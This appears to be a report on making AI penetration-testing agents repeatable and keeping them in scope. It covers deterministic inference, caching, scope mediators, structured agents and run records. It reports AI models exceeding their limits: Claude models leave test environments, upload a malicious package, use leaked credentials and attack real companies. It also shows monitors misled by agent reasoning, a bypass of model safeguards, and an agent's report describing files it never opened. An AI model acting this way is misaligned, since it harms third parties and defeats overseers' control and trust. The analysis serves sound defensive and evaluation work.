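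Deterministic inference was slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary server, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. SGLang's developers adopted the same kernels and reduced the average slowdown to about 34%. In their tests of 50 trials each, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced one. LMSYS still recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it is significantly slower.

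### Cheaper ways to get the same guarantee

When one request on a shared server needs deterministic output, the whole batch has to use slower, batch-invariant kernels. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed deterministic output, throughput fell by 56%, to about 415 tokens per second.

Their own system, LLM-42, released in January 2026, lets the server generate tokens in the fast, variable way and checks them afterwards. After a few dozen tokens, the same model recomputes that stretch in a pass of fixed size, which keeps the order of addition constant. If the recomputed tokens match, the server releases them. If one differs, the server keeps the matching tokens and the corrected one, discards the rest and resumes from there. It also replaces the stored intermediate values with those from the check, so the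 fast pass doesn't affect later tokens. The server checks only requests marked as deterministic. In the 11-request test, throughput was 911 tokens per second.

CoRun, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in August 2026, uses ordinary kernels instead of batch-invariant ones. Most ordinary kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size does not change. CoRun therefore processes each prompt alone, then generates all answers in batches of one fixed size, filling empty places with dummy tokens. In one example with 32 requests, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds on the ordinary server, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. CoRun's overall throughput was 15–324% higher than with batch-invariant kernels.

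Which system is faster depends on the traffic. CoRun wastes most of its computation when few requests are active. With a single request, it was slower than batch-invariant kernels when its fixed batch size exceeded 64. It therefore suits an evaluator running hundreds of agents in parallel rather than a tester running one. LLM-42 suits a shared server where only a few runs must be reproducible.

The two groups disagree about LLM-42's speed when every request must be deterministic, as is normal on a server dedicated to testing. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one of their workloads. Zhao and colleagues found it slower than both CoRun and batch-invariant kernels. They also report that LLM-42 discarded 18% of its fast tokens on an 8-billion-parameter model and 45% on a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only some parts of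 the network and a small rounding difference may send it through different ones. Each group tested its own system against the other approach on models and traffic it chose, so a laboratory would do better to measure its own workload than to rely on either ranking.

CoRun's empirical check is also rather limited. It compared 32 prompts per model, run alone and in a batch, for at most eight tokens each, whereas the Feynman completions first diverged at token 103. The stronger support is a proof that the output cannot depend on other requests if the kernels behave as described. The proof assumes the same hardware, software, number format and division of the model among GPUs, so it does not cover a colleague who repeats the test on a different GPU.

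### Where deterministic modes fail

Batching is only one way a server's workload alters its arithmetic. A server can process a long prompt whole or in chunks. It processes many prompt tokens at once but generates an answer one token at a time, so it may compute the same text in two ways. It can also reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text. Agents trigger all of this constantly, because at every step the harness resends the whole transcript, including the model's own output.

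Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether the deterministic modes of SGLang and of vLLM, the other leading open-source server, kept token scores identical to the last bit under these variations. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations passed every comparison. The fourth, SGLang with one of the two attention kernels tested, passed every batching test but matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between text generated token by token and the same text processed in bulk. On Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations failed some tests in every category. Switching on a deterministic mode therefore does not guarantee repeatability for every model. The results do not show that agents would diverge in most runs, however, because a mismatch in the last bit usually leaves the chosen token unchanged.

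Vosti, published in September 2026, is a server with a machine-checked proof that scheduling and stored results cannot affect the scores. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and generated tokens 1.36–3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode but more slowly than SGLang's. The guarantee covers one fixed deployment on one GPU, excludes mixture-of-experts models, and assumes that the compiler is correct. Qin and colleagues point out that a deterministic server can be consistently wrong.

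Prefix caching, the reuse of stored results, can change an agent's output even when the tester avoids batching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) ran 80 tool-use tasks on small open models, one request at a time, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. With caching off, repeated runs matched in all 277,280 tokens and in their probabilities. With caching on, the agent's trajectory differed from the uncached one in 37.4% of tasks for a 7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights, and in 82.5% for the same model compressed to 4-bit weights, a common way to fit a model on a small GPU. The differences occurred mostly where the top two candidate tokens had nearly equal scores. In one set of 4-bit runs, caching changed 19 of the 42 tokens that led the runner-up by less than 0.1, and none of the 8,038 that led by more than 3.

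Caching affected single questions much less than agent tasks. At 16 bits, it changed the output for only 3.5% of mathematics problems. An agent task involved about ten requests, so one changed token had many chances to affect later output. Caching did not make the model measurably worse. Of 1,300 paired mathematics answers, 13 became correct with caching and seven became wrong, a difference within chance.

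Two runs with caching on can also differ from each other, because the second reuses state cached during the first. The study traced most of this to a second cache in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, which keeps whole conversations in memory by default. With that cache on, 31 of 80 tasks changed on repetition, compared with one when it was off. Turning it off made requests only about 5% slower, whereas recomputing every prompt made them three times as slow. Restarting the server between runs also clears the state and took about two seconds. Llama.cpp's command for erasing the cache reported success but left the cached state in place.

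*Causal Agent Replay* reports that a local model replays exactly with one request at a time and a fixed seed, but exact replay also requires the cache to be off or to start in the same state.

### What hosted models still offer

A tester who uses a hosted model controls none of these mechanisms and can change only the settings the provider exposes, which have become fewer. According to *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rejects any request that sets the temperature to a non-default value, and Anthropic never guaranteed identical outputs at temperature zero. A developer reports the same error in a forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*. Happe and Cito could not have lowered the temperature to reduce the wide variation in their Opus 4.7 results.

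OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers' models, handles the same restriction differently. Its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* says that it ignores a temperature setting for Opus 4.7, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says the same of Claude Sonnet 5. This is worse for a tester than an error, because the request succeeds and the harness logs a temperature of zero that had no effect. In a comparison between providers, one model may then be running at temperature zero and another at its default.

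OpenAI introduced a seed parameter in November 2023. Its *Advanced usage* guide says that Chat Completions, one of its developer interfaces, gives "(mostly) deterministic" output when the seed and all other settings are the same. A user on OpenAI's developer forum reports that Chat Completions now marks the seed as deprecated and that the Responses interface has none (*Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*). OpenAI has also archived the recipe that explained the feature, *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023).

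OpenAI introduced the seed alongside a system fingerprint, a code returned with each answer that identifies the current combination of model weights, infrastructure and settings. OpenAI (2023) expected its updates to change the code a few times a year and warned that answers could occasionally differ even when the seed, settings and fingerprint matched. The fingerprint is therefore useful for detecting changes to the service, but it can't prove that two answers were produced by the same arithmetic. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on Azure, also promises only a "best effort" and says that a higher limit on output length generally makes answers less repeatable, as one would expect if each extra token is another chance to diverge.

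None of these providers guarantees identical output. Settings also differ between models from the same company, so a tester needs to check the documentation for the exact model and interface and keep a dated copy. This applies to Google's and xAI's models too.

### Choosing a set-up

| Set-up | What it gives the tester | What can still vary | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Access to models whose weights are not public, with no server to run | Batches, caches, hardware and unannounced updates | The same saved prompt gives different text, sometimes with a new fingerprint; a setting may also have no effect and give no warning |
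| Self-hosted model, one request at a time, cache off or reset | Exact repetition on the same machine and software, with ordinary kernels | Hardware, drivers, server version and leftover cache | A run matches after a restart but differs after other work |
| Self-hosted deterministic server | Exact repetition while many runs share the server | Whatever the server's guarantee leaves out, such as some models or cached prompts | A run matches on an idle server but differs under load or after reusing a cache |

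For most laboratories that test one agent at a time, the middle option is the simplest. It needs no special kernels, and its main drawback is that it leaves the GPU underused. The deterministic server makes sense when an evaluator needs hundreds of runs and can't wait for them to finish one by one. Both options require a model with public weights, which rules out Claude, for example. A client who wants to know what a particular hosted model can do to its network can't learn that from repeatable results on a different model.

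A tester should check the chosen set-up before relying on it. One way is to save a long prompt from a real run and send it repeatedly under the conditions expected in the test: alone and alongside other requests, with an empty cache and a full one, and after a restart. The outputs should contain several hundred tokens, since short ones may end before the first near-tie. It helps to compare the probabilities as well as the tokens, because the probabilities can differ long before any token changes.

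When two full runs diverge, the first difference usually shows where the cause is. If the model received identical prompts and settings at that step but produced different text, the cause is in the sampling or the server. If the prompts already differed, the cause is in the harness, the tools or the target, and changing the model's settings will not remove it.

### A repeatable path is only one path

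Deterministic inference makes one path repeatable but does not make it representative. Temperature zero selects the most likely token at each step, which can lead to an unlikely path overall. Suppose an agent starts with the web server with probability 0.6 and the file share with probability 0.4. The most likely next step has probability 0.35 after the web server and 0.9 after the file share. If each choice is a single token, temperature zero always produces the web-server path, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21, and never the file-share path, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

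Someone judging a test can mistake repetition for confirmation. Suppose an agent finds a certain flaw with one seed in ten. A supplier who happens to use one of those seeds on a deterministic server can show the agent finding the flaw in five runs out of five, but those runs amount to a single success. With five independently chosen seeds, the chance of five successes would be 1 in 100,000. Anyone assessing a perfect record should therefore check whether the seed changed between runs.

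The same problem affects comparisons. Running an old and a new prompt with the same seed doesn't keep the two runs on the same path, because any change in wording alters the probabilities from the first token onwards. If only the new prompt finds the flaw, the result may be luck. Determinism is more useful for checking a change that should have no effect, such as a rewritten log module. If the prompts, settings and target responses are meant to stay the same, any difference in the trajectory points to a mistake.

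Running the agent with several recorded seeds helps with both problems if the tester chooses the seeds before the test and reports every result, including runs that found nothing. The spread of results across seeds then indicates how much any one result depended on chance.

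## Limiting what the agent may decide and do

Deterministic inference makes a model's choices repeatable, but only testers who can run the model themselves can use it. Anyone who controls the harness can give the model fewer choices, even if another company hosts it. Limits on how the agent works leave fewer points at which two runs can diverge, which raises the κ^L ceiling on matching runs. Limits on where it may act let an auditor rely on the scope without trusting the model. Neither kind of limit can replace the other, because an agent confined to a single machine can still take a different path every time, and a script with no free choices will still attack the wrong company if someone mistypes the address.

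### A tool call with a mediator

The mediator is the part of the harness that uses fixed rules to decide whether to execute an action the model proposes. Noumi and colleagues set out a procedure for it to follow on every tool call. Their platform, Inspectra, limits its SQL-injection tool to 30 minutes per call and each session to 60 minutes. Suppose the agent proposes running sqlmap, a program that checks whether visitors to a website can insert commands into its database queries, after earlier calls have used 45 minutes of the session.

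1. The mediator logs the request and the time.
2. It compares the target with the authorised scope. If the target is outside, the mediator returns a refusal and runs nothing.
3. It compares the time already used with the session ceiling. Since 45 is less than 60, the call may proceed.
4. It cleans the arguments and rejects any that contain a second target.
5. It sets a deadline equal to the per-call limit or the time left in the session, whichever is shorter. Here that is 15 minutes. It then runs the command.
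6. It adds the time taken to the session total and logs both, with a fingerprint of the result.
7. If the command reached the deadline, it labels the test for this class of weakness "bounded by time".
8. It returns the output to the model, marked as data so that the model does not treat it as instructions.

Because logging comes first, an auditor can see what the agent tried to do as well as what it did. However, the published procedure writes its second entry only after a command has run, so a refused request leaves the same trace as one that crashed the harness. Logging each refusal with its reason would fix this. Without the label in step 7, readers of the final report couldn't tell whether "no SQL injection found" means that sqlmap finished and found nothing or that the mediator stopped it halfway.

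Noumi and colleagues state that with this check the probability of an out-of-scope action is zero, even if an attacker controls the model, because the model can only propose actions. The argument comes from operating-system security, where a small trusted component called a reference monitor checks every access a program requests.

The guarantee depends on how accurately the mediator can predict what a command will do. A command may name an authorised web server that redirects the tool to another company's site. A script may work out an address only when it runs, and an authorised machine may have its own internet connection. A tester who gives the agent a general command shell therefore also needs a firewall that blocks connections outside the scope. A short list of tools, each with a separate field for the target, is much easier to check than a shell.

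Passwords need similar rules, since an agent often finds them during a test. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, describes a review in which researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, examined 111 studies. Before an agent tries a password it has found, the researchers want a record of where the password came from, who owns it, which target the agent may try it on and when it expires. A mediator could refuse any login attempt without such a record.

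### Why a rule in the prompt is not enough

Writing "only test the authorised host" in the prompt is much easier than using a mediator, but Noumi and colleagues call it a request, not a control. The model may choose a forbidden command by chance, lose track of the rule as its context fills up, or follow instructions found in the target, such as a source code comment addressed to any model that reads it. A mediator would refuse the proposed command in each case, whereas relying on the prompt alone can lead to an attack on someone else's system.

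The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show how important such limits can be. Its September assessment covers the three break-ins it had reported in July and a fourth, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, every prompt left out the scope but told the model that it had no internet access. A configuration error in the test environment made that statement false, and nothing enforced the boundary it implied.

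The false statement may have made matters worse. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly describing the internet as simulated. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic later showed each tool output on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions.

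Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and had nearly the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the transcript with various changes. Adding evidence that the company was real made no difference. The model acted against the company in about 69% of unmodified continuations, in 23% when the site displayed a notice forbidding access, and in none when a message from the operator forbade access.

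Instructions affect behaviour, but their effect can fade quickly. Anthropic inserted a reminder into the Mythos 5 transcript, shortly before harmful actions, that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model never stopped without a reminder. It stopped in 90% of continuations when the reminder came immediately before, in 55% when one turn had passed since, and in 40% after three turns. The original run contained 1,881 actions, so by the end a rule in the opening prompt would have been far back in the transcript.

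This experiment is a harsh test, because the model was continuing an attack already under way. A scope stated at the start might have prevented the attack. But Anthropic's September simulations cast doubt on its July view that a prompt with a clear scope would probably have kept its models off the internet altogether. The simulations included capture-the-flag tasks whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably higher than in an ordinary test, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right when they concluded that the internet was simulated. Even so, a tester can't treat a written scope as evidence that the agent kept to it.

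### Enforcing the boundary in more than one place

A mediator that checked only the address in each command might have missed one of these incidents, because the internal research model reached the internet through the exercise's own target machines. Their addresses were in scope, but they had an internet connection they should not have had. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and isolation would have worked however the model worded its commands.

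Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators of models with reduced safeguards to run tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without internet access by default, and to verify the isolation before every evaluation. Prompts must list the permitted targets and actions and phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"), because an instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open. A false claim about access may lead the model to misread what it sees.

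Evaluators must also monitor each run as it happens and stop it if the agent goes out of scope. The monitor can be a set of fixed rules or another model. A model can recognise a suspicious action that no rule covers, but only with some probability. Anthropic ran the incident transcripts through the classifier that approves or blocks actions in Claude Code, its programming agent. The classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary exercise.

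A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can repeat the agent's mistakes. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's statements that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user messages, commands and outputs, the monitor flagged about 50%. A scope check should therefore depend on the agent's next action, regardless of the reason it gives.

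A harness that restricts an agent also needs to let it stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by giving it an address that another machine was using. It tried to abandon the task, but the abort command failed because of an error in the harness. It tried to abort seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic also re-ran the internal research model from the point where its target disappeared, with a working command for ending an impossible task without penalty. The model used the command within four turns in every continuation. Anthropic now asks evaluators to confirm beforehand that each task is solvable, since an agent with no legitimate route left is more likely to look for one outside the scope.

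### Removing decisions that the model need not make

Enforced scope does little to make runs more alike. For that, Noumi and colleagues recommend taking routine decisions away from the model.

The limits start with the selection and order of material. If a model decides which files in a customer's source code deserve attention, two runs may examine different files. Inspectra's fixed sorting rules prevent this, because every later stage starts from the same list. The rules need maintenance. For example, a customer can include the project's installed libraries in the upload, and the system must then sort tens of thousands of files by other people before it reaches the customer's own code. Noumi and colleagues advise excluding the usual library folders by name and documenting the exclusion. A rule that wrongly discards a file will discard it in every run, so agreement between runs won't reveal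 the error.

A second measure is to limit the number of turns, where a turn is one reply from the model and any tool call that follows. A shorter run contains fewer sampled decisions and leaves fewer turns in which an early difference can grow. Noumi and colleagues say the limit keeps exploration from diverging, but this is too strong, because two runs can diverge at the first turn and remain different until the limit.

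They also have the harness check every message between agents against a schema, which specifies the fields the message must contain and the type of each. An agent reporting a possible weakness in free text may write "probably exploitable" in one run and "worth a closer look" in the next, and the agent receiving the report may react differently. If the schema requires an address, a type of weakness and one of three statuses, most of that variation disappears. In Dhage's office-task experiment, a fixed format for the plan made at least 98% of runs consistent, which suggests that the effect can be large.

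Schema checks also catch missing work. Noumi and colleagues found that an agent sometimes finishes normally without writing the requested file. Without a check, the next stage skips a whole class of weakness and the report looks clean. Their harness writes an empty but valid record with a note of what went wrong. They do not report how much any of these steps reduces variation between runs, so a team that adopts the steps should compare repeated runs before and after.

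### Time limits and call limits

Inspectra limits both the time and the number of turns for most of its parts.

| Part of the system | Time limit | Turn limit |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator, which plans and delegates | 180 minutes for the whole run | 50 |
| Each reconnaissance agent | 30 minutes | 60 |
| Each exploitation agent | 30 minutes | 15 |
| Report writer | 30 minutes | 40 |
| SQL-injection tool | 30 minutes per call | None |

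A time limit can make a run harder to repeat. If a scan takes between 29 and 31 minutes, depending on network traffic, and the limit is 30 minutes, the scan finishes in some runs and the agent receives the full result. In others, the mediator stops the scan and the agent has to continue without results for the last few ports. A small difference in speed has then changed what the agent observes, which may affect what an adaptive agent does for the rest of the run. A limit on calls doesn't have this effect, because two runs that have matched so far reach it at the same step.

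Time limits on a whole run have the same problem. An agent completes fewer turns in 180 minutes if the model's server is busy or the tester has switched on a slower deterministic mode. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the exercise automatically shut down its target machine after 24 hours, while the internal research model was still working on it, and the model then went looking for the target elsewhere. A faster run might have finished before the shutdown and stayed within the exercise.

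Testers can't do without time limits, however, because a call limit does not stop a tool that hangs. Noumi and colleagues had a scan that normally took under an hour run for six because one tool kept investigating a single parameter. They model such running times with a Pareto distribution, in which most calls finish soon and a few take extremely long:

Pr(X > x) = (xₘ/x)^α, for x ≥ xₘ

X is the running time, xₘ is the shortest possible running time, and α describes how quickly long times become rare. This α is unrelated to the measure of adaptivity. Without a time limit, the average running time is infinite if α is 1 or less.

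To choose the limit, let v be the value of a completed call and c the cost of each minute. A call that has already run for β minutes has a chance of about α/β of finishing in the next one. Waiting another minute is therefore worth about vα/β and costs c. The two are equal at

β* = αv/c

If a completed call is worth as much as 60 minutes of running time and α is 0.5, the best limit is 30 minutes, which is what Inspectra uses for SQL injection. The formula balances a call's value against its running time but does not account for repeatability. A tester who needs matching runs should also avoid setting the limit close to times when calls often finish. One way is to restrict the work itself, for instance to a fixed range of ports or number of requests, and set the time limit high enough to stop only calls that have gone wrong.

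Noumi and colleagues add that limits on single calls do not limit the total, since many short calls can add up to a long run. They therefore also set a ceiling for the session and reserve 5–10% of it so that the agent can still report what it did not cover.

### What structure does to capability

Two systems that move much of the work from the model into ordinary software did better than agents that were free to choose their own actions, at least in the laboratory.

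*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for attacks that pass through several machines. The model writes short Python functions instead of shell commands. These functions combine five high-level tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, search a machine for information, and copy data out. Conventional programs carry out each task. When a function includes a move to a certain server, for example, a program looks up which known weaknesses make that possible, finds a matching exploit in a library and runs it. Incalmo also keeps the list of machines, services and passwords in a database that the model can query, so the information does not have to stay in the model's context.

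Singer and colleagues built 40 test networks of 22 to 50 machines, some modelled on real breaches. Incalmo captured at least one important machine or file in 37 of them. The best competing system, which used the same model (Claude Sonnet 4) with a command shell and an expert's prompt, did so in three. Incalmo's successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. The fixed programs seem to account for much of the gain, because Incalmo also worked in most networks with a much smaller model, and worked poorly when language models carried out the five tasks instead.

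A possible reason is that, in the logs of the less restricted system, 47–90% of tasks had nothing to do with a successful attack and 6–41% failed because of incorrect commands, depending on the model and the network. According to the review that Markovic describes, most failures to move between machines came from outdated information about the network, such as an expired password. Incalmo stores this kind of information outside the model.

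CHECKMATE, which Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, introduced, leaves more of the execution to the model but controls its plan more tightly. Classical planning is an older branch of AI that represents a situation as a list of facts, and each action by the facts it requires and the facts it produces. CHECKMATE repeats four steps:

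1. The planner compares the known facts with its library of actions and lists those that are possible.
2. The model picks one from the list.
3. The model runs the action from a template that already contains the tool and its options, with the target's address and other details filled in by the planner.
4. A set of rules, or a model if the output is irregular, turns the result into new facts.

If a scan finds the web application Confluence, for instance, the model can search for Confluence exploits in the next round. The model still chooses what to do, but only from a list of feasible actions.

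The templates remove an important source of variation in security testing. Wang and colleagues observed that Claude Code, on its own, scanned every port in one session, the 1,000 most common ports in another, and a list it chose itself in a third. On one target, it scanned several partial ranges before finding the vulnerable service on port 8191, and it took 26 steps to break in. CHECKMATE scanned every port first and broke in in three steps.

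CHECKMATE gained an interactive shell, which let it run commands on the target, in 88% of its attempts on 120 deliberately vulnerable applications. Wang and colleagues separately tested consistency by running each task three times with both systems.

| Measure | CHECKMATE | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in all three runs | 100% | 75% |
| Variation in cost | 0.129 | 0.451 |
| Variation in time | 0.093 | 0.325 |

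Variation here is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The 100% can't describe shell access on the whole benchmark, where 12% of attempts failed to get it, so it must come from a selection of targets or a looser definition of success. The test measured whether runs succeeded and what they cost, so two runs could match on both and still have used different exploits. Still, the test is some of the most direct evidence that structure makes a security agent's results more consistent.

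### The objection that limits remove what the test should measure

A client hires a tester to learn what an attacker could do, and an attacker is not limited to five tasks. If the harness supplies the exploits, the result may reflect its library more than the model. An agent that can only run exploits from a library also cannot find a flaw that nobody has reported yet. Incalmo uses only known vulnerabilities and does not account for defenders. Anthropic notes that some of its tools were built with the research scenarios in mind and that real networks would require new ones. Wang and colleagues themselves call fixed sets of actions and states too restrictive for penetration testing.

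The benchmarks also favour structured agents. Singer and colleagues judged the tasks in their logs against their own reference solutions. An agent wastes time if it departs from a known route to the goal, but nobody knows the route through a client's network beforehand, and the same detour there might reveal a weakness that the library does not cover.

Newer models may also need less help. Anthropic reports that in some trials Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a simulation of the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax with only a command shell, which Sonnet 3.5 could not do without Incalmo's tools. Sonnet 4 and 4.5 are well behind the models available at the end of 2026, so the gap between 37 networks and three is probably a poor guide to how much structure helps today. This weakens the capability argument for structure, but a better model can still act differently from one run to the next, for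 example by choosing different ports.

Some limits reduce an agent's adaptivity more than others. Enforcing the scope removes only actions the tester had no right to perform, and a template for a port scan removes a choice that rarely benefits from creativity. Neither prevents the agent from changing its plan. In the Equifax simulation, for example, Incalmo's model broke into one web server, could get no further from there, and moved on to another, where it found the passwords it needed. A closed list of exploits is much more restrictive, because it determines which weaknesses the agent can find at all.

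A tester can therefore keep the mediator for every run and vary the other limits to suit the purpose of the test. Templates and fixed lists help with a weekly check that last month's repairs still work. A search for unknown weaknesses needs a freer agent and more runs, and the tester should report both. When evaluating a model's abilities, the tester has to publish the action list with the score, since the same model could score very differently with a different list.

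### Human approval

Many firms set a stricter limit by having a person approve what the agent does. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*, reports a survey published in November by CREST, an accreditation body for security-testing companies. It covered 26 providers of threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the methods of particular attackers, and focused on financial services. Although 81% used AI beyond experiments, none of the 11 regulated providers that answered the question let it carry out testing activities autonomously, while one commercial provider did. Among all respondents, 62% thought autonomous actions required the client's explicit approval. The sample is small, but the fully autonomous agents in most research papers still seem to be unusual in regulated work. CREST now also offers accreditation for AI-enabled testing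 that is "controlled, authorised and professionally supervised".

Approval gives an auditor a named person who accepted responsibility for an action, which a mediator's log can't provide by itself. But the CREST study warns that delays for approval may affect conclusions about how well an organisation detects and responds to attacks. Suppose an agent finds an administrator's password at two in the morning and a supervisor approves its use at eight. A real attacker would have used it at once, while the night shift was on duty. The delay gives the defenders six more hours to notice the theft, which may make them look better than they are. It could also make them look worse if their alarms respond to many suspicious events in quick succession, because the pauses could spread those events out.

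Requiring approval also makes runs harder to repeat. Two supervisors may decide differently about the same command, and the same supervisor may take a minute one day and an hour another, by which time a login session has expired. Fixing the random seed does not control these differences. The study recommends documenting changes to the test conditions and considering how they affect the conclusions. In practice, the log should show when the agent asked, what the supervisor saw, what they decided and how long it took.

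A firm can reduce the delays by having people approve categories of action before the test starts. The mediator can then let routine scans through immediately and hold back only the riskier steps, such as changing data or using a stolen password. This works only if the categories are precise enough for fixed rules to apply, as with "scan these 20 addresses". A person would still have to interpret an instruction such as "avoid disruption".

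## Recording a run so that it can be replayed

An auditor can use a supervisor's approval or a mediator's refusal only if the harness records it. A tester who wants others to examine or replay a run needs a run manifest and an event log. The tester completes the manifest before the first command, listing every version, setting and starting condition. The log then lists everything that happens, in order. Anyone replaying the run needs the manifest to restart the harness in the same state and the log to supply the stored model outputs and tool results.

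### The run manifest

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | The dated version requested, the version named in the responses, and any model allowed to answer in its place |
| Settings | Temperature, seed, output limit and everything else in the request as sent |
| Prompts | The instructions, scope text and tool descriptions in full |
| Harness | The commit (an identifier for one exact version of the code), with its retry and stopping rules |
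| Tools | The version and configuration of each tool, and any files left over from earlier runs |
| Target | The image or snapshot, or the dates and addresses if the target is live |
| Provider policy | The usage policy in force and the results of the check prompts described below |
| Authorisation | The rules of engagement or signed grant, with its dates and the name of the person who gave it |

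The manifest needs a dated model version because a provider can point a general name at a new model at any time. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, sent all their requests to "deepseek-v4-flash" and acknowledge that their records don't establish which version answered. Even a fixed identifier doesn't guarantee the same behavior. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) compared the labels that 14 model deployments gave to the same prompts on two days. For 13 of them, the labels varied no more between the days than within one. The exception, gemini-3.8-flash, gave each prompt the same label in all five runs within a day, but a few labels changed overnight under the same identifier. The manifest therefore also needs the dates of the run. Providers also retire old versions, which makes a later re-run impossible unless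 the tester used an open-weight model and kept a copy.

The harness should record the settings from the outgoing request, because its configuration file may not match what it sends. In the experiments of *Replayable Financial Agents*, the logs recorded a temperature of zero for the Claude models although the harness had sent no temperature, so those results were obtained at the provider's default. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) describes its trials as running at temperature zero, then notes that Claude Opus 4.8 rejects that setting on Amazon's Bedrock service.

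A saved prompt template doesn't show what the model received later in the run. An agent run by Noumi and colleagues wrote a final report that contradicted its earlier evidence and described files it had never opened. The early evidence had dropped out of the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. In their example, a window of 200,000 tokens holds 12,000 tokens of fixed instructions, and each phase of the test adds 28,000, so the seventh phase pushes out the first. For an auditor to discover this, the harness has to save the complete text of every request in the event log. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) adds the chat template to the items to save. This is the wrapper that turns a list of messages into the model's raw input. Testers can save it for an open-weight model, but hosted services may not disclose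 theirs.

The harness commit matters because a minor rule in the code can change a result. When the harness in *Replayable Financial Agents* could not find a permitted decision in the model's answer, it filled in the last option on the list, and the logs do not distinguish these defaults from real decisions. The same flaw would have worse consequences in a security harness that recorded "not vulnerable" for every unreadable answer.

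Files left over from one run are easy to forget and can affect the next. Happe and Cito point out that Cochise discards each executor without resetting the Linux machine where it ran commands. The SQL-injection tool sqlmap, for instance, saves its results for each target and reuses them the next time. A second run can therefore report an injection without repeating the requests that first found it. The tester should start from a clean machine or list the leftover files in the manifest.

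Noumi and colleagues recommend recording the provider's usage policy and the basis of authorisation for every scan, and treating both as compliance evidence. The authorisation entry should identify the document that grants authorisation, since "authorised: yes" alone doesn't prove that anyone granted it.

### When the provider changes its policy

Noumi and colleagues used a component to write adversarial prompts for authorised tests. It suddenly began refusing work, which they link to events at Anthropic in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 and suspended it for all users on June 12, when the US government imposed export controls after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic restored access on July 1 with a new safety classifier, a separate AI system that blocks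 suspicious requests. The classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In a later post, Anthropic lists penetration testing among the activities it expects to block on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to legitimate users.

A tester who misses such a change may take the agent's lack of findings as evidence that the target is secure, because an agent that refuses to write exploits can produce the same report as one testing a secure system. Noumi and colleagues recommend requesting dated model versions and running a fixed set of check prompts at the start of every campaign. Dated versions protect against a replaced model, but they would not have prevented these refusals, because a provider can change the classifier without changing the model. Check prompts can detect both kinds of change.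 The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* makes a similar point about benchmarks, that any score measured with the classifiers on describes a system that keeps changing.

A tester could save 20 requests from earlier authorised runs, covering each kind of work the agent does, such as reading a scan, choosing an exploit and judging a finding. Before a new campaign, the harness sends each request several times and compares the refusals and answers with the stored ones. If five requests that always succeeded now fail, the tester learns of the problem before the agent touches the target. The check is worth repeating at the end of a long campaign.

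A provider can weaken a model's answers without refusing, and a count of refusals would miss this. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's plan, at the launch of Fable 5, to limit, without telling the user, the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models. Anthropic's current documentation lists that category under ordinary, visible refusals, but some of the check prompts should still have known correct answers so that a drop in quality can be detected.

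If the provider blocks the work altogether, the tester can switch to another company's model. Noumi and colleagues estimate that a single provider with one eighteen-day outage a year is available 95.1% of the time, and that adding a second provider raises availability to about 99.8% if their outages are independent. A run with the second model is a new test and needs its own manifest.

### The event log

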